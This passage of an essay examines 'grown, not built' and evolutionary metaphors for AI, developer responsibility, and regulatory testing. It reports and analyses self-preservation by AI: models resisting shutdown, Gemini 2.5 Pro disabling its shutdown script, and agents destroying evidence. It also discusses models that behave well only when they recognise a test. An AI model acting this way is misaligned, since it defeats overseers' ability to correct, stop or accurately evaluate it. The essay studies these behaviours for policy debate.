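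He applies the comparison to what pre-training does but not to the models it produces. He writes that today's laboratories are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals, and by ghosts he means imperfect replicas of what people have written. People wrote the training text, and they also choose the examples for later training and decide which tasks earn a reward. This is much closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild, although a developer has more control than a dog breeder, who can only choose among the puppies that are born. The developer can write out the desired behaviour and train the model to copy it.

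The comparison with wild animals suggests that a model would resist shutdown because it has a survival drive. A ghost in Karpathy's sense might also resist, but because it learned from human writing, which contains many characters who plead for their lives, lie to their captors or plan an escape. The people who wrote those stories evolved, so a network with no history of survival could pick up some habits of survival from the stories.

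Boudry would call this only the appearance of self-preservation, and he compares apparent deception by a model to a chatbot's declaration of love. A moth whose wings mimic something else also deceives without intending to, but its genes spread if the trick works, whereas a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is a fair point about the word "deception", but it is weaker for models that companies keep or withdraw according to users' reactions. An agent can destroy evidence even if it is only imitating a character in a thriller, and Boudry concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough.

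To try to separate imitation from planning, researchers could train two small models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about machines or people resisting their own destruction, then give both the same tasks and threaten to interrupt them. If the model trained without the stories resisted much less often, imitation would be a large part of the explanation. If both resisted equally, and the researchers had ruled out confusion over conflicting instructions, Omohundro's argument would be more plausible. Such confusion seems to have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to disable its shutdown script.

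The difference in origin also matters for forecasts. Human abilities grew enormously in a few thousand years while human genes changed little, and some people infer that AI abilities could also suddenly outrun the training process. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope calls this a bad analogy because the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost. Humans escaped this limit by passing on knowledge through culture. Network training never had this limit, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. AI may still improve suddenly, but the human example is a poor reason to expect it.

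These differences may not be permanent. Karpathy thinks models could become more like animals with further training, or diverge from them for good, as aeroplanes did from birds. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy says engineers should try to make models somewhat more animal-like. One idea he would borrow from animals is having many agents compete with one another. If engineers also copied the winners and deleted the losers over many rounds, they would add the selection for survival that present models lack.

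### Responsibility

The word "grown" can imply a gardener, but it draws attention to the part of the process nobody controls. A company that says its chatbot "grew" into a flatterer leaves out that its staff may have kept the versions with the most daily users. The word fits a model's release least well, because the company decides whether and when to sell the model and what testing to do first.

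*Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines how researchers use evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, artificial life and the study of existential risk. Some accounts in these fields present AI as a non-human species under the same pressures as organisms. Nugen argues that such accounts encourage people to picture AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, and asks researchers to work with other disciplines on the limits of these analogies. The grammar of the accounts helps to explain Nugen's concern, since a sentence like "AI will compete with humans for resources" makes AI the actor and leaves out the companies that build it, buy the computers and profit from them.

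Hendrycks's paper is a partial defence of such language. His argument was about competition between companies, and he used the species story to describe where that competition might lead. But a reader who remembers only the species story will look for the danger in the AI systems themselves and overlook the competition between the companies.

In an older criticism, *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) collected statements by AI researchers who called their own methods "magic" or "alchemy". They noticed that people describe deep learning as both beyond explanation and accurate enough to reveal who someone is. This combination, they argue, protects the makers, who can take credit for the accuracy and say they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

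One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photographs from a dating website to predict sexual orientation. Their system was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski could not be sure how it did this, but suggested that hormones before birth affect both faces and orientation. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation. The photographs were all of white people who had picked them to attract a partner, so the system may have been responding to grooming, pose or lighting as much as to face shape. Someone who calls the result a mysterious insight is unlikely to ask how the choice of photographs affected it.

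Campolo and Crawford's criticism of describing AI as magical only partly applies to biological analogies. People who call a system magical discourage further questions, whereas most researchers who call it an organism want to examine how it works. But "nobody designed it" can serve as an excuse in both cases. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) describes how hype lets developers claim that they have built something very powerful but have no responsibility for it or control over it. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, extend the criticism to law and argue that developers invoke magic to avoid legal and moral responsibility.

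Not understanding a powerful AI system doesn't excuse a developer for the harm it causes. Developers who know they don't understand a system have more reason to test it before exposing other people to it, and more reason to hold it back if the tests are poor. The law on dangerous animals already works on this principle. In England and most American states, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it injures a visitor, however carefully they built the cage. They didn't design the tiger and couldn't have predicted the attack, but they chose to keep it. A company that has told the public for years that its models are unpredictable would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

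Müller and colleagues make a related argument from the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues think governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because experts disagree about AI and its development is not transparent.

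Boudry objects that the principle counts the harm a technology might do and ignores the harm of going without it. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, caused by fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced. He also cites the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID-19 itself caused far more of them. Yet he has some sympathy for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks, which he credits to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His objection is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to test, because a test takes weeks or months and produces information that both sides want.

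### Trials and permits

The comparison with biology seems to lead to drug trials. Regulators approve some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work. The United States approved lithium for mania in 1970, for example, and psychiatrists still debate how it works. On this view, if researchers can't establish from a model's weights that it is safe, they should establish it by trial, as doctors do.

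In June 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the best current analogy for AI is "to cars, airplanes, or drugs". He chose these products because they are essential to the economy and "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly", which has nothing to do with biology or opacity. His model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. An aeroplane is very unlike an organism, since engineers specified all its parts.

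Under Amodei's proposal, models trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to pass tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those three dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei adds that more powerful systems may later need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials that could be made into weapons.

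The argument is better without the biology. A product that can kill many people should undergo tests whether or not its makers understand it. Opacity matters at the next step, when the regulator decides what evidence to accept. For a new wing, engineers can submit calculations as well as flight-test results, because they have a reliable theory of how wings bend. Nobody can calculate how most drugs will affect patients, so the regulator relies on trials. AI models are currently more like drugs in this respect.

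Drug trials would still be a poor template. A trial tests one drug for one condition in people who resemble its future patients, while a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and some of its users will search for inputs that nobody tested. A control group shows how patients do without the drug, but it can't correct for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Trials are also slow. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and a language model would be long obsolete by then. In the same essay, he calls for faster drug approval, partly by letting AI predictions replace some experiments, which would make the approval of drugs slightly more like that of aeroplanes.

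Other proposals rest directly on biology. *Evolvable AI* calls for AI "reproduction" to remain under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can't enforce this until they can measure when a system is able to evolve. They suggest an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, alongside the usual checks for bias, deception and dangerous abilities.

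Evolutionary theory helps regulators decide what to look for. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, so removing any one of them stops it. A regulator could require that no agent be able to start a copy of itself without a person's approval, and could test for this without understanding the model's internals. Even Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But such a rule would not stop a model that never copies itself from helping someone make a biological weapon.

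### Effects on the public

Campaigners who tell lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built" assume that the choice of metaphor changes opinions. There is some evidence that metaphors and opinions are correlated. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected about 12,000 responses in which people gave a metaphor for AI, and sorted them into 20 dominant metaphors. These metaphors, together with the attitudes implicit in them, accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. That is a lot for a question about metaphors, but it doesn't show that metaphors change opinions, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief.

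An experiment can show whether wording affects opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a nationally representative online survey in which different people saw different descriptions of AI. Those who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect by themselves but changed the effect of the text. So wording can shift opinion, but one description promised benefits and the other warned of disaster, so the difference may have little to do with metaphor itself.

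The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies public communication, tested ways of talking about AI between December 2022 and August 2024. It compared metaphors, values and other framings in short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives a total of 8,255 participants across all three methods. The brief based on this work, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends combining metaphors with explanations, values and particular issues. Someone who followed that advice would explain training when telling a lawmaker that AI systems are "grown".

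Researchers could test the effect of "grown" directly and cheaply. They could give a few thousand people the same account of a chatbot that had harmed a user, changing only whether the company "built" or "grew" it. They could then ask how much the company was to blame and whether the government should require tests before release. Nugen's worry suggests that people who read "grew" would blame the company less, while campaigners hope that they would want more testing. Both may be right, in which case campaigners would have to decide whether more support for testing was worth people blaming the company less.
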